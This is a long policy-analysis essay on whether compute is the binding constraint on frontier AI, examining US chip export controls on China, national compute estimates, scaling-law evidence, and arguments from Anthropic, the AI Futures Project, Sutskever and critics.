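# Is compute still the binding constraint on frontier AI if AGI is near?

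## What it means for compute to be the binding constraint

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The word covers both a stock of chips and the arithmetic operations they perform. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, on the theory that a country with less compute will build weaker AI. Chip denial means keeping advanced AI chips, and rented access to them, from a rival state.

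The theory holds only if compute is scarcer than the other things an AI developer needs, such as ideas, skilled researchers, data and electricity. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), calls compute, without qualification, "the binding constraint on frontier capability", where the frontier means the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic, an American developer that has an interest in the matter because it competes with Chinese labs, says those labs have "world-class talent" but are limited by a shortage of compute. Sceptics usually cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models came close to American ones on fewer chips.

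The dispute matters more if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. Here, AGI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all cognitive work, and "near" means within about five years. Forecasts from 2026 differ widely. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal writes that many leaders of frontier labs expect scaling laws to keep holding, meaning that performance will keep improving predictably as models, data and compute grow. If so, he says, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI, since it means a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, put the median expert's date for AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey set a demanding standard for AGI, which had to outperform the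 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If the fast forecast is right, the relevant chips already exist or are on order, whereas the slow forecast leaves time to build new factories.

### An input can matter without binding

Suppose a bakery has one oven that can bake 40 loaves an hour, bakers who can shape 60, and flour for 100. More bakers or flour would not raise its output above 40 loaves an hour. A second oven would raise it to 60, at which point the bakers would become the limit. The oven is currently the binding constraint, which is the input whose increase would raise output most because the other inputs are less scarce at that moment.

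Compute is the binding constraint only if more of it, with the same people, data and methods, would get a developer further than more of any other input. Showing that AI needs enormous amounts of compute does not establish this. A bakery needs flour to make bread, but if it has plenty to spare, a competitor could not hold it back by buying up a tenth of its flour.

The binding constraint also changes over time. Evidence that compute held labs back in 2023 does not establish that it does so now, just as a second oven changes what limits the bakery. The inputs to AI also substitute for one another more readily than ovens and flour do. A lab short of chips can have its researchers look for methods that need fewer, so compute can be more or less binding rather than simply binding or not.

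The limit can differ between countries too. According to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*, China has millions of science and engineering graduates, spare grid capacity and plentiful data, but no adequate domestic source of computing power. By contrast, Rostoum says American firms have the capital and engineers, but electricity increasingly limits how much working compute they can get, because queues for a grid connection last years. She sees compute as the binding constraint on frontier AI everywhere, with its supply limited mostly by chips in China and increasingly by power in the United States.

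### What the chips are for

Developers use compute in three ways. Training compute produces a finished model by adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Research compute is for the experiments, trial runs and data generation that come before and around the final training run. Inference compute runs the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question or write software. An AI instance is one running copy of a model working on its own task, and the supply of inference compute limits how many instances can work at once.

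Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak operations per second, at a standard low numerical precision, by the H100's. This conversion ignores memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is in practice.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. It estimates that about half of OpenAI's 2025 compute went to inference and the rest to research and training. It also says that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. A leading lab therefore has much more compute than a run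 of that size needs, and uses much of it for other purposes.

These uses now overlap. In reinforcement learning, developers set a model a goal, such as solving a hard mathematics problem, and let it experiment. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American firms now devote more than half of their computing resources to such techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. Much of that work is inference done for training, as the model generates attempts at the goal. The chips are still not interchangeable. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* stresses that the compute able to train a frontier model differs from the compute able to serve an existing one, so a single national total can mislead.

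### Effective compute

Chips do not determine results by themselves, because better methods get more out of each operation. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute yields, given the methods in use. Multiplying the two gives effective compute:

**effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency**

If a leading lab has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and we set its efficiency at 1, its effective compute is 1,000,000. A rival with 100,000 H100-equivalents and methods three times as efficient has an effective compute of 100,000 × 3 = 300,000, or 30% of the leader's. To draw level, the rival would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's. If the leader adopts the rival's methods, the rival's share falls back to 10%.

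How fast methods spread therefore matters as much as who invents them. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances made in one country soon spread to the other or get stolen, which would make the ratio of chips between them the deciding factor.

In the identity, ten per cent more chips and ten per cent more efficiency raise effective compute by the same amount, so the binding factor is the one a lab finds harder to increase. The identity does not show which one that is. It also omits inputs that effective compute cannot replace, such as data that no one has collected.

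Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes algorithmic efficiency harder to measure. Hindustan Times describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. For the lab using distillation, this looks like a jump in algorithmic efficiency. But the leading lab can't use the method to advance because it has no stronger model to learn from. A high efficiency figure for a follower may therefore partly reflect compute that another lab used.

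### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who say that compute decides the AI race may mean that it determines who reaches a capability first, whether a follower can reach it at all, or how widely each side can then use it. People often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

Who reaches AGI first depends on relative effective compute. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of about one to two years, or half to one generation of models. The usual measure of such a lead is the frontier lag, the number of months between the first model to reach a given capability level and a follower's model that matches it.

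Whether the follower can reach AGI at all depends on the absolute number of chips it can gather in one place. If the leader's largest training run uses a twentieth of its national stock, a follower with a tenth as many chips can match that run by committing half of its own. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one lab to keep up. Harithas judged that China could match runs of about 100,000 chips, the largest in the United States when he wrote, and possibly the several hundred thousand expected next. He also expected a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if the trend held, and thought a patchwork of smuggled, modified and domestic chips would then no longer be enough.

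How widely each side can use a capability depends on inference compute, and a lab can succeed at training a model but lack the compute to serve it. In July 2025, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a model that Mint says went straight to the top of the global leaderboards. Within days, the company acknowledged complaints that the service was painfully slow. Mint attributes slowdowns and usage limits at Chinese labs to a shortage of chips for running models.

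Wide use of AI depends on more than chips, however. Astral Codex Ten identifies applications as the field China is most likely to dominate, because it is ahead in most advanced manufacturing and can push AI into factories and drones with less resistance. This is compatible with Mint's evidence, since a weaker model built into many machines can matter more than a better one with few uses, and a country can be good at finding uses for AI while lacking the chips to serve them all.

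### Why chip denial rests on the answers

If compute determines who reaches AGI first, denying chips to a rival lengthens the leader's lead. If the rival can get there anyway, denial delays it, and the value of the delay depends on what the leader does with the time. If chips limit how many instances each side can run, denial still has an effect after the rival has trained, copied or stolen an equally good model. If compute does not bind at all, denial costs American companies sales and changes little else. Much of the disagreement over export policy is about which of these is true, and the policy has moved back and forth.

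The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued its first rules on advanced AI chips in October 2022. According to CSIS, Chinese firms acquired about 790,000 A800 and H800 chips, which were modified for the Chinese market, before a second round of rules blocked those sales in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the second round replaced a test based on how fast chips exchange data with one based on performance density, and extended the restrictions to less capable chips and more countries.

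In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide and set allocations by country. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule but left existing controls on China in place, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. That summer the White House reversed a recent restriction and let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip less advanced than its best.

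The larger change was the December 2025 decision to permit sales of the H200. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours tight controls, calculated that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20 and called such exports a substantial departure from the administration's strategy. Records released by a House committee show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the entries read "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Policy changed direction again in November 2026, when BIS issued a rule against renting Chinese companies access to chips located abroad, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports.

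### How much compute each country has

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China, based on an October 2026 estimate by Epoch AI. *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Other estimates range from three to sixteen times as much, largely because they count different things. The highest comes from an IFP study, which the Russian trade outlet ServerNews summarised in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* ("China gets round US sanctions through the cloud").

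| Estimate | What it counts | US to China |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, projection for end of 2025 | Number of AI chips | 3 to 1 |
| Segal, May 2025 | Performance of chip clusters | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Processing power supplied since 2022 | 7 to 1 |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | Total processing power | 10 to 1 |
| ServerNews, October 2026, reporting IFP | Compute for training AI | 16 to 1 |

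The lowest figure is the least informative because it counts weak and strong chips equally. The others differ by a factor of three, partly because we don't know how much compute China has. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute, and Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips would be the majority at the upper bound.

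ChinaTalk estimated China's total compute by two independent methods and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents both times, but the agreement offers limited reassurance because both estimates are very uncertain. The supply-side estimate adds up chips bought, smuggled, made at home and rented abroad, and its author is confident in it only to within an order of magnitude. The other estimate, in a companion article, calculates that China's workloads need about 558,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that 20% of its chips are in use at any moment. The article gives a plausible range of 10% to 30% for that share, which would put the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. IFP's later figure, 4.6 million in October 2026, falls inside that range. Epoch AI estimates that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months, so some of the increase since April may be growth.

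National totals also don't show how the chips are divided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than either ChinaTalk or IFP finds in all of China. But Google spreads its chips over many products and customers, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI. For a contest between labs, the relevant ratio is between the amounts of compute that the best-supplied developer on each side can use for its models. A government able to pool its country's chips could make that ratio much narrower than seven to one.

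## The case that compute decides who leads

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the best-known version of the compute argument in January 2025. DeepSeek had just released a cheap reasoning model, Nvidia's shares had fallen by about 17%, and some commentators had concluded that chips mattered less than people had thought. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper training made restricting chip exports more important. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) restates the argument and adds two scenarios for 2028.

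Anthropic competes with the labs that chip denial would hold back. According to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026), DeepSeek charges about 28 cents for output that costs $25 on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and its V4 Flash model entered a public ranking for web-interface coding ahead of Opus 4.8. Anthropic has also pressed for chip denial in the Senate. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's interest in the policy is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake, though it doesn't make the company's argument wrong.

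The argument has five premises:

1. Capability rises predictably with compute.
2. Developers spend efficiency gains on better models, not on fewer chips.
3. Both sides obtain most efficiency gains, so the ratio between their chips persists.
4. Finding such gains takes experiments, and experiments take chips.
5. AI that does AI research makes a lead in chips compound.

There is good evidence that capability has risen with compute and that developers have used efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to reduce their compute. Observers have seen methods spread between rivals, and the argument depends on this continuing. Labs clearly use many chips for experiments, but it is less certain how much their discoveries depend on those chips. The claim that a lead will compound is a forecast.

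### Capability rises with compute

Amodei, who helped document some of the first scaling laws while at OpenAI, illustrates them with made-up figures. If a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model might solve 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points, so a rival with a tenth of the money stays 20 points behind. Amodei thinks a tenfold increase may be the difference between an undergraduate's skill and a PhD's.

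He has held a broader version of this view since 2017, when he called it the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". In the February 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, he says that clever techniques matter little compared with seven things: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that still works at much larger scale, and two conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Since two of the seven concern data, the hypothesis alone doesn't show that compute is the scarce one.

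Amodei also says that Anthropic now sees the same steady gains in reinforcement learning, across many kinds of task. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning like those for pretraining. Other companies have published curves showing such gains on mathematics contests, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's word that the gains hold across many kinds of task.

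The older kind of scaling has had a better independent test. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to separate the effect of scale from improvements that all developers shared and from the lasting skill of particular companies. To do so, they fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning:

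**log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder**

Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score *p*, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, or 90% to about 95%.

Over the period, the training compute of the top-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold, while shared improvements in method had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Because compute enters the equation as a logarithm, these gains should be compared in orders of magnitude, which gives 3.7 for compute and 0.9 for method. Mertens and colleagues attribute to scale 77% of the performance of the best early model and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period.

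This strongly supports the first premise at the frontier. The relation is weaker away from the frontier, and across all 809 models compute explains only 32% of the differences in scores. The data also end in March 2025, when reinforcement learning was still a small part of training. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute from a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, so their figures leave out the compute used for the research behind the model.

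### Efficiency gains buy better models

Methods improve, so any given capability needs fewer chips each year. Amodei thinks people who conclude that developers will need fewer chips overall are treating AI as a product of fixed quality that only gets cheaper.

Amodei uses the term "compute multiplier" for an improvement that makes each unit of compute go further. A twofold multiplier halves the cost of a result, whether from $10 million to $5 million or from $100 million to $50 million. According to Amodei, every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and very occasionally finds one of about 10. His team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms together gave a factor of about 1.68 a year. By January 2025 his guess was about 4 a year.

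A lab that had planned to spend $100 million can use a twofold multiplier to save $50 million and still get its 60% score. Or it can spend the full amount on a model that would otherwise have cost $200 million, which would score about 66% on Amodei's illustrative curve. He says that labs choose the better model because more intelligence is worth so much to them, and that only their finances limit what they spend. Each chip then becomes more valuable as methods improve, because it yields more capability. Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* likewise calls it misleading to conclude from DeepSeek's efficiency that compute matters less.

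Spending has followed this pattern so far. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2% of US GDP. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025. Model prices have fallen steeply. Axios reports that OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by 80% three weeks after launch.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains how spending on compute pays for itself in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. Compute costs a lab roughly $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, he says, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt by serving models to customers. Anthropic can put the difference into training. This depends on better models continuing to earn more than they cost. If customers became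 content with cheap models, labs would have less reason to use their efficiency gains to scale up.

Better methods help a rival with fewer chips, but they also help the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a fixed level of performance, from a performance effect, which lets every developer get more from the same investment. In its example, the developer with the largest investment is the first to train a model with a given capability. Further efficiency gains bring that capability within reach of a developer with a moderate budget, but by then the same gains have taken the larger investor well past it. Compute in this example determines the order in which developers reach the capability, but it doesn't prevent the smaller one from reaching it.

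### Methods spread, so the chip ratio persists

Efficiency gains that labs in both countries adopt don't change the ratio between the two countries' effective compute. Amodei expected both sides to soon use DeepSeek's innovations to train far larger models.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, says in *Why America Wins* that labs learn each other's methods by reading papers and technical documents, talking to each other's models, and hiring each other's researchers. The group thinks this is why the big companies in both countries are within a year or so of each other. A government could try to stop the leaks, but security tight enough to work would slow research, and many researchers would quit.

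The MIT study gives this premise mixed support. Mertens and colleagues found that company-specific methods explain 14% to 34% of the differences in scores, depending on which models they included, while improvements shared by everyone explain only 3% to 10%. By their estimate, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft about 60 times as much, which suggests that some advantages last.

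Mertens and colleagues still conclude that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to compute, because these advantages matter mainly for smaller models. That conclusion is more secure for progress over time than for competition between rivals in the same year. A 5,000-fold increase in compute outweighs almost any difference in method, but rivals in the same year differ much less in compute. If one has seven times as many chips, the other could cancel that advantage with a secret method that is seven times as efficient. The study found efficiency differences of this size among smaller models, but it doesn't show that a frontier lab has such a method.

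Methods may also spread less in the future. Anthropic says Chinese labs seem to be moving from open release to keeping their best models proprietary. The AI Futures Project expects both governments to tighten security quickly but doubts they will stop the leaks by 2027 or 2028.

### Better methods take chips to find

Anthropic also argues that a lab can't make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms alone, calling algorithmic improvements "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a lab with more chips can test more of them.

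DeepSeek's chief executive has named access to computing power as the company's main obstacle (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). How American labs divide their compute also suggests that it is a constraint. Dylan Patel estimates that a leading lab uses about 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing the models it releases, and 40% for serving customers. He says the main training stage of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, a small part of the company's computing capacity.

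These figures show that labs value experiments, but not how many discoveries they would have made with fewer chips. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of measured algorithmic progress comes from methods whose benefit grows with scale.

The last premise applies this reasoning to AI systems that do the research themselves. Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their successors, turning an advantage in compute into an advantage in methods and then into a durable lead in AI. In 2025 Amodei was more cautious, writing only that a temporary lead could possibly become a lasting one. The AI Futures Project modelled the process and found that a thousandfold increase in top-level researchers would make progress only 25 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

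The claim that a lead compounds is hard to reconcile with the claim that methods spread. If every discovery soon reaches the rival, the leader's extra experiments help both sides, and the chip ratio alone sets the size of the lead. If discoveries stay private, the leader can pull away, but a follower can also keep a breakthrough to itself. More chips help in both cases, but the resulting lead differs greatly in size. The durable lead in Anthropic's paper requires American labs to keep more of their discoveries private than they do now, which is partly why Anthropic calls for action against distillation.

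### One leading power or two

Amodei predicted from these premises that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips, but saw it as an open question whether China would.

Amodei argued that if China got millions of chips, there would be two leading powers, and he feared that China might then pull ahead by putting more talent and money into military uses. If China didn't get them, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a time. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting that many chips. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, he argued, but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon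 afterwards, he said that whether DeepSeek stayed near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get.

Amodei's threshold of "millions of chips" now separates the two countries less clearly than it did. China as a whole probably has several million H100-equivalents, but they are spread over many users. Dylan Patel says that the leading Chinese labs have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, apart from ByteDance, which has significantly more. Dean (2025) estimates in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, that data centres needed about 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in 2024. At that rate, the leading labs other than ByteDance each have at most 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents, far below Amodei's threshold.

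Anthropic's 2026 paper focuses more on the length of the lead. In its first scenario for 2028, the United States has tightened controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off China's access to rented compute abroad and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China doesn't match the breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, the United States has left the gaps open or loosened the rules. Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese government has pushed for their rapid adoption in the economy and the armed forces, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI data centres across much of the world.

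The paper says a lead of 12 to 24 months "may be possible" but gives no calculation for that figure. It does cite a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it restricted access further. The paper's scenarios cover only two of the four possible outcomes. They omit the cases where China catches up despite tight controls and where the United States stays well ahead without them, which are the cases that would show whether the policy made the difference.

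### From a fivefold advantage to a few months

The AI Futures Project also says that "it all comes down to compute", but it expects a much shorter American lead than Anthropic hopes for. It forecasts that China will lag by only three to six months through 2028, even though it estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. The Carnegie Endowment similarly reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

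The reason is that no American lab has the country's whole supply. By the group's estimate, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and didn't use all of it for AI, OpenAI had 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. In the forecast, China begins to pool its chips in 2026 and puts 10 percentage points of its 15% share into a single national project, while the leading American company reaches 15% to 20% of the world total. The American advantage therefore falls from five to one to at most two to one.

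A simple formula shows how much this matters. If a leader has *R* times the follower's compute, both use the same methods, and effective compute grows *g*-fold a year on both sides, then:

**lag in years = log *R* / log *g***

Dean projects that the leading company's physical compute will grow 3.4-fold a year through 2027. Amodei guesses that better methods add another factor of 4 a year, which makes the combined growth 13.6-fold. The table shows the lag at both the 3.4-fold rate, which counts only chips, and the combined rate.

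| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Source of the ratio | Lag at 3.4-fold growth | Lag at 13.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1 | AI Futures Project, leading projects, low | 4 months | 2 months |
| 2 to 1 | AI Futures Project, leading projects, high | 7 months | 3 months |
| 5 to 1 | AI Futures Project, whole countries | 16 months | 7 months |
| 11 to 1 | Anthropic, whole countries under tighter controls | 24 months | 11 months |

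The formula's results come close to both forecasts, though neither group says it used the formula. Differences in the chip ratio can explain most of the gap between three to six months and 12 to 24 months, without any disagreement about how AI works. A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean a smaller lead, because when progress is faster, the same difference in effective compute takes fewer months to close.

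The short lag therefore depends on the assumption that China pools its chips. Dean calls his projections of who will have the compute "uncertain but informed". The AI Futures Project considers its assumptions generous to China, since they include weak enforcement of the controls, almost complete pooling by 2027 and very little pooling in the United States. It also accepts that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came only in the 2030s.

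Compute has since become more concentrated in the United States. Dylan Patel says that OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and will each have more than 5 by the end of the year. He expects the two to take 40% to 50% of the world's new compute next year. He describes no comparable concentration in China, where the leading labs remain separate.

Two gigawatts is 10 to 20 times as much as 100 to 200 megawatts, which the formula converts to a lag of roughly 11 to 29 months. Anthropic estimates that the American lead is now "at least several months", and Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the difference in compute "doesn't matter that much" right now. Compute alone therefore predicts a larger gap than the one that exists, unless the true lead is near the long end of Anthropic's estimate.

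Anthropic attributes the shortfall to distillation and to chips that Chinese labs smuggle in or rent abroad. Patel's figures suggest another reason. If the largest training runs use no more than 200 megawatts at a time, a well-supplied Chinese lab could attempt one of similar size by giving up nearly all other uses of its compute. He expects leading labs to put a growing share of their compute into training as AI systems take over more of the research, which would make the American advantage in chips matter more than it has so far.

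## The case that better methods and other inputs loosen the constraint

Critics of the compute argument often combine several objections. Some think a rival denied chips will still reach any given capability eventually, because each capability takes less compute every year. Others think that extra compute no longer improves models much, that AGI will come from a method that needs little compute, or that something other than chips is in shorter supply. These objections need different evidence, and some contradict each other. For example, calling electricity the real bottleneck assumes that more working compute would still be worth having, which contradicts the view that scaling has stalled.

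### Any fixed capability gets cheaper

As methods improve, a rival that lacks the compute for a capability today may be able to achieve it in a few years with the chips it already has. Denying it more chips then delays the capability without preventing it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the London foreign-affairs institute, argues that controls alone will "largely fail" to slow Chinese AI, partly for this reason.

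Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers how falling compute requirements would affect an international agreement to ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move AI chips into monitored data centres. Once developers could train a dangerous model with less than the permitted amount, states would have to lower the limit. If requirements kept falling, developers could eventually use clusters too small for anyone to monitor and, in the extreme case, a single consumer graphics card. Barnett cites estimates that the compute required falls between 3-fold and 60-fold each year. Even at the lowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four.

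Barnett's agreement would also restrict research into better methods. Chip denial has no such provision, so falling requirements should undermine it sooner.

A rival may not need to train a frontier model itself. Barnett notes that such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but can then run on a cluster of only a few. The largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A state that steals or downloads a finished model therefore avoids training, where a chip shortage hurts most, though it still needs many more chips to run the model widely.

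Some military uses of AI do not need frontier compute. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) reports that Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on processors roughly a fourteenth as powerful as Nvidia's H200. It also describes a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. These examples are good evidence against equating military danger with training compute, but they provide little evidence about AGI, since a model that recognises radar components does one narrow job.

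Hampton (2025), in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*, distinguishes two aims of denying China chips: keeping it behind the United States and keeping it below a particular level of capability. Falling compute requirements threaten the second aim much more, because the United States can use the same methods and should stay ahead. A lasting lead may be enough in an economic or military contest where relative strength decides the outcome. It offers little protection if the AI can help make a biological weapon, because a state that gets that capability second can still use it. Denial then delays the threat, and how much that helps depends on whether anyone uses the time to prepare defences.

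The Chatham House commentary's evidence is also weaker than its conclusion. The commentary accepts that export controls limit the compute available to Chinese companies, then points out that DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model anyway. This shows that the controls didn't stop DeepSeek, but showing that they didn't slow it down would require some estimate of what DeepSeek could have built with more chips. The commentary also cites widespread smuggling, but that is an enforcement problem. If anything, smuggling suggests that compute is scarce, since people rarely break the law to get an input they could easily do without.

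Efficiency figures can also overstate the saving. Hampton observes that many improvements reduce training compute by using more compute whenever the model runs. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get much of their ability this way. Barnett worries that such models could become dangerous while staying under a limit on training compute, but he adds that they might need clusters large enough for states to monitor. In that case, a rival could train the model with few chips but lack the chips to run it at its full ability.

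### The claim that scaling has hit a wall

If more compute no longer adds much capability, a country with a seventh of the leader's chips is at little disadvantage. This would undercut the first premise of the compute argument.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) argues that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with only modest gains on selected benchmarks. It predicts that future progress will come from useful applications such as Anthropic's coding and legal tools, and cites industry analysts who think language models have become commodities that differ only in price and ease of use. It also says that GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu built with Huawei chips, codes about as well as American models. It concludes that if superintelligence isn't close, strict export controls deprive American chipmakers of their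 largest foreign market for little in return.

Benchmark results since then contradict the claim of a plateau. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on it in August 2025, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, the best score rose by about 9 points a year. Part of the latest rise came before the Brookings commentary, but the index shows no sign of the slowdown the commentary described.

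ARC-AGI-3 gives a cleaner before-and-after comparison because it came out a month after the commentary. It tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard software.

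However, a rise in capability doesn't show that compute caused it. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with different software around it, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its working context. The model was the same in both tests, so the extra 37 points didn't come from more training compute. This is evidence that methods matter, but not evidence of a plateau.

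Part of the reason all models seem alike may be that tests have become too easy. In the equation Mertens and colleagues fitted, described in the last section, seven times the compute adds about 0.67 to the log-odds of a score. That raises a model's score from 50% to 66% on a hard test, but only from 95% to 97.4% on an easy one. Two models can therefore seem interchangeable on ordinary tasks even when extra compute helps as much as before.

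A weaker form of the plateau claim, that benchmarks exaggerate how useful models have become, is harder to dismiss. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel he found it confusing that models do so well on hard tests while their economic impact lags far behind (*Ilya Sutskever*). One of his explanations is that developers take inspiration from the tests when they choose what to train on, much as a student might practise for 10,000 hours to win programming contests and learn little else. Labs may have prepared for ARC-AGI-3 in this way. But this explanation concerns how well training carries over to new tasks, and Sutskever draws a different conclusion from it than Brookings does. He expects further breakthroughs and thinks they will come from new ideas.

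### A different route to AGI

Sutskever divides recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". He says a hundred times more scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. His main reason is that models generalise far worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone designing a scoring system for each manoeuvre, while a model needs vastly more examples and feedback its developers have carefully set up.

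He also argues that important ideas have needed little compute to discover. AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics processors. The experiments in the original paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, each used at most 64 processors from 2017, which he estimates is equivalent to about two of today's. He says there are now more companies than ideas, because scaling led everyone to do the same thing.

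Dwarkesh Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A lab with 50 promising ideas and few chips may be unable to tell which one will work at full scale. Sutskever replied that his company has enough compute to prove its ideas, because larger rivals use much of theirs to serve customers and spread the rest over many projects. But he accepted that more compute helps build the best possible system, and that it becomes "one of the big differentiators" when everyone uses the same approach.

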